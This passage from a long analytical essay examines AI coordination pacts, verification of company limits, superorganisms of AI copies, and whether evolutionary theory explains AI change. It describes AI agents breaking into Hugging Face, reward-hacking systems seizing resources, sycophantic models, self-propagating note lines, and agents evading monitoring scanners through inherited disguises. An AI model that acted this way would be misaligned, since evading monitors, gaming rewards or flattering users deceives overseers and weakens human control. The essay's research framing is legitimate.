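Assadi cites the campaign against CFCs, gases that damage the ozone layer, as an example of successful coordination without a world government. Conditions were unusually good because manufacturers found substitutes, every country joined the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and anyone can sample the air for the gases. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions soon fell.

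The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. An agreement to limit AI copying would face a similar problem, because a few copies on rented chips leave hardly any trace, though large data centres are easier to find.

Some writers expect advanced AIs to solve this by showing one another their code, or by jointly building machines to enforce their treaties. Assadi doubts this would be easy, since neural networks may be as opaque to themselves as brains are to people. One party can also sabotage a jointly built machine. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants had to write software for checking nuclear warheads and hide a flaw in it that expert readers would miss. The winning program could mistake an object with very little fissile material for a real warhead.

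AI companies have made their own proposals for restraint. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits on AI models based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (Stanciuc 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the company, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

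Four days later, Anthropic's chief science officer responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), publishing Anthropic's own figures and offering to collaborate on shared measures. These statements are good evidence of foresight and of some shared preference for restraint, but weaker evidence of commitment, because Pachocki's plan, as Kaplan describes it, relies on each company to adopt the limits individually.

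Detection is even harder. Kaplan points out that perplexity reflects only the first stage of training, not the reinforcement learning that follows. A company could therefore stay within the limit while making its models much more capable by other means. Limiting one trait shifts competition to traits that have no limit.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers three more measures: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators verify such figures. But inspection can reveal trade secrets. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had extensive access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic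 redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to withhold information that could speed up other developers.

Assadi, following the political scientist James Fearon, identifies the same obstacle between states. The United States might struggle to prove that its nuclear weapons could survive an attack without revealing how to destroy them. For now, rivals have to trust the inspector, though cryptography might one day let a company prove that it had kept to a limit without revealing anything else.

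Companies may also need permission to cooperate. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September 2026, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety. A law could solve this problem and also bind companies that would never volunteer. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a speed limit on AI self-improvement among the principles Amodei proposes for legislation. But a US law would not bind Chinese developers, so covering every developer would still require a treaty.

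### Copies that act as one

AI systems might coordinate better than companies or states if they were copies of one another. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) developed this idea for emulations, software models that reproduce the behaviour of particular human brains. Shulman expected competition to favour "superorganisms", groups of related copies whose members would sacrifice themselves for shared aims. In a talk that year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he extended the argument to other intelligent programs.

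Self-sacrifice would make the copies very productive. An owner could save an emulation when it was rested and alert, run a fresh copy for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. A member of a superorganism would accept this, unlike an emulation that wanted to go on living. Regular deletion would also keep the copies' values from drifting apart, because each copy would be replaced from the same saved state before experience changed it much. Each human body gets a similar fresh start by growing from a single cell.

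Shulman thinks superorganisms could then make treaties with one another. Each would contribute copies to joint inspection teams that could enter any territory. The inspectors could send only short, public messages, and they would regularly be reset to a saved state to erase any secrets they had learned. Several superorganisms could form a singleton by extending such arrangements.

The game with 100 lineages shows why large groups might restrain themselves even without a treaty. Suppose the lineages form four blocs of 25, each acting as one. If a bloc races, its members gain 250 units in total but bear a quarter of the harm, or 625 units, so a bloc that cares only about its own total will hold back. But racing also makes a bloc stronger relative to the others, because it loses 375 units overall while each of them loses 625. Blocs that fear conquest may care more about relative strength than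 about their own totals, and selection also acts on relative success.

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, the economist Robin Hanson replies that neither evolution nor human history has produced shared values on such a scale. Values are well integrated within one brain, less so within a family or firm, and much less within a nation. Copies have to adapt to their different jobs, and their values may change along with their skills. Resetting all the copies to one version would keep them loyal but discard what they had learned. Hanson also thinks contracts and property rights can secure most of the gains from cooperation at lower cost. He concludes that copying might make organisations somewhat larger, but not as large as a civilisation.

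Hanson is probably right that shared values do not guarantee coordination, since copies with the same aim can still have different information. But unlike the humans in his examples, two identical copies that know they face exactly the same choice and reason in the same way can each expect the other to do whatever it does. Some decision theorists conclude that the copies should then cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma, while others hold that each should still defect because its choice does not cause the other's. This expectation becomes less reliable as the copies' instructions and circumstances diverge.

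Some of the agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 pooled their methods, while others refused to take part. Copies of one model may well coordinate more easily than human strangers, but a common origin does not make them a single agent.

### Whether designed minds would last

Menezes (2016), in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, argues that minds outside evolution would not remain active long enough to govern anything. His example is a program that slides numbered tiles into order and scores 100 points for finishing, minus one for each move. If the program learned to alter its own scoring rule, it could give itself an infinite score without moving a tile. Menezes expects every designed superintelligence to find such a shortcut eventually and become inert. Evolved minds would stay active because evolution removes those that don't persist.

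If Menezes is right, AI systems that ended selection among themselves would eventually stop working and leave the world to any that were still evolving. He concludes that protecting an AI's goals makes it more dangerous, because the AI would have more time to start an evolutionary process before it became inert.

Menezes's argument depends on which rule the program uses to judge the change. If it uses its original rule, it should prefer to solve the puzzle for 98, because rewriting the rule would leave the puzzle unsolved and score nothing. Omohundro expects AIs to protect their goals for this reason. Menezes's prediction fits a system that wants a high score for its own sake, and cheating on tests by AI agents suggests that training can produce something similar. But such a system would not necessarily be inert, because it might also seize resources to protect its score.

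Oddly, the argument also implies that differences in persistence could favour stable minds even if no one designed an evolutionary process. If some designed minds rewrote their goals and stopped, only those that kept their goals would still be running. An order that depended on one AI could still collapse if that AI stopped, so dividing the work among several would be safer.

### The cost of control and whose values it protects

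Hanson has a different worry, that central control would decay. In *Will World Government Rot?* he observes that individual organisms, firms, software systems and empires tend to grow rigid with age, while competitive industries and whole ecosystems keep renewing themselves. A world government would have no outside rivals to expose its mistakes, and any failure would affect everyone. *Beware Competent World Govt* also warns of a government that works well but has bad values. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan's similar warning that a global totalitarian state could stagnate without falling behind anyone.

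These drawbacks apply mostly to a singleton that manages everything. A narrow agreement that limited only how fast AI systems could copy themselves would still let companies and ideas compete. But agents would then look for advantages the agreement did not cover, as AI companies might under a limit on perplexity. Each loophole they found would be a reason to extend the controls.

An agreement also protects the values of those who make it. People ended most blind selection among cattle for beef and milk, not for the cattle's benefit. Boudry and Friederich suggest that superintelligent AIs would be masters of their own fate, but that would not guarantee anyone else control over theirs. A pact among AIs could prevent them from destroying one another and still leave people with no say in it.

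Timing also matters, because a pact that ends selection preserves whatever selection has already produced. Suppose that selfish AI systems start as 1 per cent of a population and spread 10 per cent faster than the rest. A pact that fixed everyone's share after ten generations would leave them with less than 3 per cent. After 60 generations, they would have 75 per cent and would probably set the pact's terms. Shulman fears that competition could give emulations "quite inhuman values" before they managed to form a singleton, so he recommends selecting and testing the earliest ones carefully.

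People are therefore in the best position to make such an agreement at stages 1 and 2, when they still decide which models run and the parties are a few companies and governments. AI could help them by drafting terms and checking compliance. At stage 3, AI systems that allocate resources might negotiate faster and monitor one another better than people could, but people would need to know whether those systems still represented them. By stage 4, the AI systems able to reach an agreement might have no reason to include people.

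## Whether Darwinian language explains change in AI or only redescribes it

A pact among AI systems to end selection would achieve little if selection had never explained much about them. Some philosophers and economists doubt that Darwin's theory explains much outside biology. They accept that firms and technologies change and that some outlast others, but question what anyone learns by calling this evolution. Applied to AI, their doubt runs:

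1. Variation, selection and inheritance fit almost any changing population, so they rule out almost nothing.
2. What happens to AI depends on training methods, prices and people's decisions.
3. Engineers and economists already study all of these.
4. So an evolutionary account renames familiar events without explaining or predicting them.

Premise 3 is the one to test, because a trait might spread for a reason that neither engineers nor economists are looking for.

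### From universal to generalized Darwinism

Generalized Darwinism is the claim that variation, selection and inheritance explain change in any suitable population, including populations of firms or laws. The biologist Richard Dawkins argued for the idea in his well-known 1983 essay "Universal Darwinism", claiming that complex adaptations on any planet arise only through the selection of things that replicate. In Edge's *This Is My Vision Of "Life"*, he repeats that any life elsewhere will be Darwinian, but calls this a conjecture.

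The social scientists Hodgson and Knudsen (2006), in *Why We Need a Generalized Darwinism*, point out that Darwin thought selection acted on language. They say the theory suits populations whose members differ, can perish, face local shortages, and can keep solutions to their problems and pass them on. A full explanation of change in such a population must cover where new variants come from, how useful information survives, and why some members last longer or multiply faster. Hodgson and Knudsen do not regard this as an analogy. In their view, firms and animals share a few general principles, just as pebbles and planets obey the same laws of motion despite having little in common.

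Their 2010 book, *Darwin's Conjecture*, applies these principles to business practices, legal systems, technology and science. It distinguishes replicators, the information that gets copied, from interactors, whose success determines how much copying happens. A firm is an interactor and its routines are replicators. Similarly, an AI product would be an interactor and its weights or training recipe a replicator.

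Their best argument is against the view that human purposes make Darwin irrelevant. Purposes have causes too, and organisations that choose deliberately still compete with one another. If kennels that breed unpopular dogs go out of business, selection acts on kennels as well as dogs. Learning does not replace selection either, because something has to keep the useful acquisitions and drop the rest. Children who inherited everything their parents acquired would inherit their wrinkles, and an AI agent that passed on its entire memory would pass on wrong answers and expired passwords.

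Hodgson and Knudsen accept that Darwinian principles are "necessary but not sufficient". For example, selection can't explain why some birds are drab and others colourful without knowledge of their predators and mates.

### Decisions in firms

In 1950 the economist Armen Alchian imagined thousands of drivers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which had petrol stations. An observer who knew which road had them could predict where traffic would continue without knowing the drivers' reasons. He argued that markets similarly keep the firms whose practices happen to make a profit.

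Two years later the economist Edith Penrose objected that biological analogies obscure the most important fact about firms, that people run them deliberately. Managers can study a market, copy a rival or try to change what customers want. Calling an innovation a mutation leaves out why anyone attempted it. Levallois (2011), in *Why Were Biological Analogies in Economics "A Bad Thing"?*, connects her criticism with her opposition to social Darwinism and McCarthyism, though political motives would not make her argument wrong.

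Her objection applies to OpenAI's withdrawal of the flattering GPT-4o update. Saying that an unfit variant died out omits what the company learned from its users and what it feared would happen next, and both are needed to understand the decision.

Alchian replied that he had used biology only to illustrate an argument that stood without it. This saves his argument but rather concedes Penrose's point about the analogy. His example of the drivers suggests a better reply, that selection explains most when many people are deciding and few can foresee what will work. An investigator can hope to find out why each of five leading developers released a model. That is hardly possible for thousands of people altering open-weight models and agent templates, many of whom could not say why their version spread.

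### Missing details and missing populations

In the early twentieth century, many biologists accepted variation, inheritance and some selection but rejected Darwin's account of evolution. Some thought that organisms passed on acquired traits. Others thought that variation ran in a few fixed directions, or that new body plans appeared in sudden jumps. Levit, Hossfeld and Witt (2011), in *Can Darwinism be "Generalized" and of what use would this be?*, conclude that the abstract principles of variation, inheritance and selection never separated Darwinism from its rivals. To tell them apart, biologists had to discover how inheritance and variation work. Levit, Hossfeld and Witt also find little evidence that the principles have improved explanations in economics. The explanations depend on specific hypotheses, which don't follow from the principles and are no easier to find with their help.

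AI development looks more like the theories of evolution that biologists rejected than like modern Darwinism, since developers pass on learned improvements, steer variation and sometimes make large changes at once. A Darwinian description that fits both AI development and the evolution of finches can't explain much about either.

Levit, Hossfeld and colleagues (2014), in *Generalized Darwinism as an Economical Theory*, call generalized Darwinism "both restrictive and empty". They argue that it is restrictive because it excludes alternatives such as sudden jumps, and empty because it reduces Darwinism to an abstract formula. These criticisms are hard to reconcile, because a formula loose enough to accommodate the alternatives does not exclude them. The charge of emptiness is fair against anyone who expects the formula to explain events by itself, which Hodgson and Knudsen do not.

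Defenders of the framework can reply that investigators can use it to decide what to look for. Rana and Singh's five checks on agent systems are useful in this way. The reviewer Matt Gers suggested adding detail by using Godfrey-Smith's account of reproduction to grade kinds of inheritance. Hodgson and Knudsen, in *Underqualified*, describe the two projects as complementary.

Reydon and Scholz (2015) raise another objection in *Searching for Darwinism in Generalized Darwinism*. They argue that Generalized Darwinism has not identified social populations that meet biology's standard. Descent and interaction connect the members of a biological population. White animals form a category but not a population, because white bears and white moths neither mate with each other nor share recent ancestors.

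Reydon and Scholz had already made a similar complaint about organizational ecology, the study of how organizations of one type appear and fail. The management researcher Dollimore answered that such populations can be Darwinian once someone specifies how organizations inherit their traits. In *Darwinism and Organizational Ecology*, Reydon and Scholz (2013) rejected this because they thought the field was too deeply incompatible with Darwinism. In a second reply, Dollimore (2014) accused them of insisting on direct biological analogies and argued that studies of real businesses already reveal replicators and interactors.

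This complaint is easier to answer for AI than for firms, because developers often record which model another came from. The IBM model on Hugging Face and its 146 descendants form a lineage. The world's AI agents are a grouping more like the white animals, though many of them compete for chips and customers. Anyone making an evolutionary claim about AI therefore needs to name the lineages it covers.

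### Change without selection

*How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* (Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber, 2014) argues that people often reconstruct what they learn instead of copying it. For example, if a lecturer misspells a word on the board, a student may write it correctly in her notes. When many learners change things in the same direction, culture converges on certain forms, called attractors. This can happen even if no form is better than the others at producing copies of itself.

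They illustrate it with two pronunciations of "data". In their invented figures, each use of a pronunciation leads on average to this many uses in the next round:

| | New uses of "dar-ta" | New uses of "day-ta" |
|---|---|---|
| Each use of "dar-ta" | 5 | 4 |
| Each use of "day-ta" | 0.1 | 5 |

Suppose each use of either pronunciation of "data" leads to five more uses of the same pronunciation. Each "dar-ta" also leads to four uses of "day-ta", which fits English better, while each "day-ta" leads to an average of only 0.1 uses of "dar-ta". If r is the ratio of "day-ta" to "dar-ta", the next round's ratio is (4 + 5r)/(5 + 0.1r). The ratio stops changing when r² = 40, so "day-ta" settles at about 86 per cent of uses, however rare it was at first.

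Counting all its effects, a use of "dar-ta" leaves 9 descendants and a use of "day-ta" leaves 5.1. At equilibrium, the selection term of the Price equation therefore lowers the share of "day-ta" by about 8 percentage points each round. The transmission term raises it by the same amount, so a form can dominate a population even though selection works against it.

Unrelated AI models could come to sound alike in a similar way. If developers train on similar text and hire raters with similar tastes, their models will converge whether or not the shared style attracts more users. The fine-tuned models on Hugging Face that resembled their siblings more than their parent fit this pattern.

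This limits the role of selection but doesn't remove it. Claidière and colleagues treat selection as the special case in which a form becomes common mainly through its effect on its own numbers. They also warn that an attractor only describes a pattern, and that the explanation lies in whatever draws learners towards it, such as the sound system of English, so "attraction" can be as empty a label as "selection". Nettle (2017), in *Hanging On To The Edges*, adds that cultural cases resemble genetic evolution to very different degrees, which he thinks seriously weakens hopes of a unified Darwinian theory of culture. AI cases vary at least as much, from agents that copy their own weights exactly to product lines that developers rebuild for each version.

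### The charge of tautology

"Survival of the fittest" explains nothing if the fittest are defined as those that survive. The same problem arises if an AI's fitness is defined as how much people run, copy or build on it. Saying that ChatGPT spread because it was fit would then only restate that it spread.

Biologists avoid circular reasoning by estimating fitness before they know which individuals will survive. In 1977 a drought on a Galápagos island left the ground finches with mostly large, hard seeds, which deep-beaked birds could crack more easily. Anyone who measured the beaks and seeds could have predicted which birds would do better. Many philosophers therefore define fitness as an organism's tendency to leave offspring, not the number it actually leaves. If a falling tree kills one of two identical twins, the dead twin was no less fit than the other. A non-circular claim about AI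 would use the price, speed or tendency to flatter users of this year's models to predict next year's market shares.

The Price equation cannot supply such a prediction because it is an identity, true by the definitions of its terms, and no observation could conflict with it. Harris derives the equation, but his predictions about self-designing AI depend on fitnesses and design probabilities that come from outside it.

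Suppose average flattery rises by 0.1 in a year. Selection or retraining could have caused the whole rise, and the equation fits both cases. Even if we correctly divide the rise between the two, we can't predict the next year's change from that division. Selection will raise the average again if flattering models keep attracting users, but not if users have tired of flattery, and the equation holds either way.

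Hendrycks compares forecasting the traits of AI to predicting eclipses before anyone fully understood gravity. But the astronomers who made those predictions had long records showing that eclipses recur in a cycle of about 18 years. No comparable record of AI populations exists, so a forecast about them depends on knowing what makes particular systems spread.

### Three claims that could fail

A fair test of an evolutionary account is whether it predicts something that engineering or economics alone does not. Evolutionary and economic explanations overlap, since Alchian's argument about selection was itself economics, so the prediction should depend on some variants leaving more copies than others, not on anyone aiming for the result. Hodgson and Knudsen could answer that a general framework does not have to pass this test, but Hendrycks's conclusion does because it is a forecast.

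An evolutionary account predicts that AI will become more flattering because flattering models gain users. Engineers have a simpler explanation based on training. If developers train on users' ratings and users rate flattery highly, each model will be more flattering than the last, even at a company with no competitors. Experiments showing that people like flattery cannot distinguish between these explanations, because both depend on people liking it.

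Researchers could give every model the same flattery test at the start and end of a year and weight the scores by each model's recorded usage. They could then use the Price equation to separate the change caused by users switching models from the change caused by retraining. If the average rose from 50 to 56, with one point coming from users moving to more flattering models and five from retraining, retraining would be the main cause. To show that users switched because of the flattery, a company would also have to randomly assign people to versions that differed only in flattery and see who stayed.

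The GPT-4o episode favours the engineers' explanation, because the flattery appeared within one lineage after the company added a reward signal. Unlike the engineers' explanation, selection predicts that developers who never train on approval will still end up with more flattering models if they release the finished candidates that keep users longest.

Evolutionary thinking is more useful for explaining traits that nobody chose but that spread because they aid copying. Nearly half of human DNA comes from sequences that spread by inserting copies of themselves, often with no benefit to the body. An agent's notes might similarly come to include the line "copy these notes into every new project". Even if no engineer wanted the line and no customer gained from it, notes that contained it would become more common. The line would then be a feature that human design cannot completely explain. In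 *The Scope of Evolutionary Thinking*, Reydon (2025) criticizes the "flattened" versions of evolutionary theory that other fields use, but thinks those fields share an interest in such features.

The rival explanation is that the line is a side effect of training. If agents built on the same model all tend to write it, it will be common even if they never copy it from one another. It might also appear in notes that agents copy for some other reason. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could add the line to a random half of a set of otherwise identical notes, then let agents choose which notes to copy in one group and have a program copy notes at random in another. A side effect of training should appear equally often in both groups, whereas selection should make the line spread only in the first. A positive result would show that selection can produce such traits, but not how much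 of commercial agents' behaviour it explains.

Evasion of partial controls could also be explained without inheritance, if each agent uses its intelligence or training to work out how to get round them. Biologists once faced the same question about bacteria that survive a virus. Exposure might make some of them resistant, or resistant mutants might already exist. In 1943 Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück grew separate cultures and exposed each one to the virus. If exposure caused the resistance, every culture should have had roughly the same number of survivors. In one set of 20 cultures, 11 had none and one had 107. This variation showed that the mutants had existed before exposure, because a mutation early in a culture's growth leaves many resistant descendants.

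Researchers could do the same with agents in an isolated system. They would start many populations from one agent and let the copies revise the notes they pass on, then stop all sharing of notes and run a scanner for the first time. If agents devise their own evasions, each population should contain a similar number of evaders. If evasion is inherited, most populations might have no evaders and a few might have many.

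Researchers can also use selection to make a numerical forecast. Suppose the scanner removes 50 per cent of ordinary copies in each round but only 30 per cent of a disguised type, and the survivors all multiply equally. The ratio of disguised to ordinary copies then grows by a factor of 1.4 per round, so a disguised type that starts at 1 per cent of the population reaches about 23 per cent after ten rounds. The scanner's overall success rate falls from nearly 50 per cent to about 45 per cent, although the scanner has not changed. In a comparison population that loses as many copies at random, the disguised type should show no consistent rise. The forecast is not circular, because researchers can measure the two removal rates beforehand and could find later that the forecast was wrong. A faster rise would suggest that agents were also inventing new disguises.

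An evolutionary account adds least at stage 1, when an investigator can often trace a trait to a training decision and ask the people who made it. At stages 2 and 3, AI systems make more of the decisions and may explain their own choices incorrectly, so records of which versions spread become more valuable. At stage 4, there would be no developer to ask about the latest copies, so investigators would have to compare the copies that spread with those that disappeared, as biologists did with the finches.
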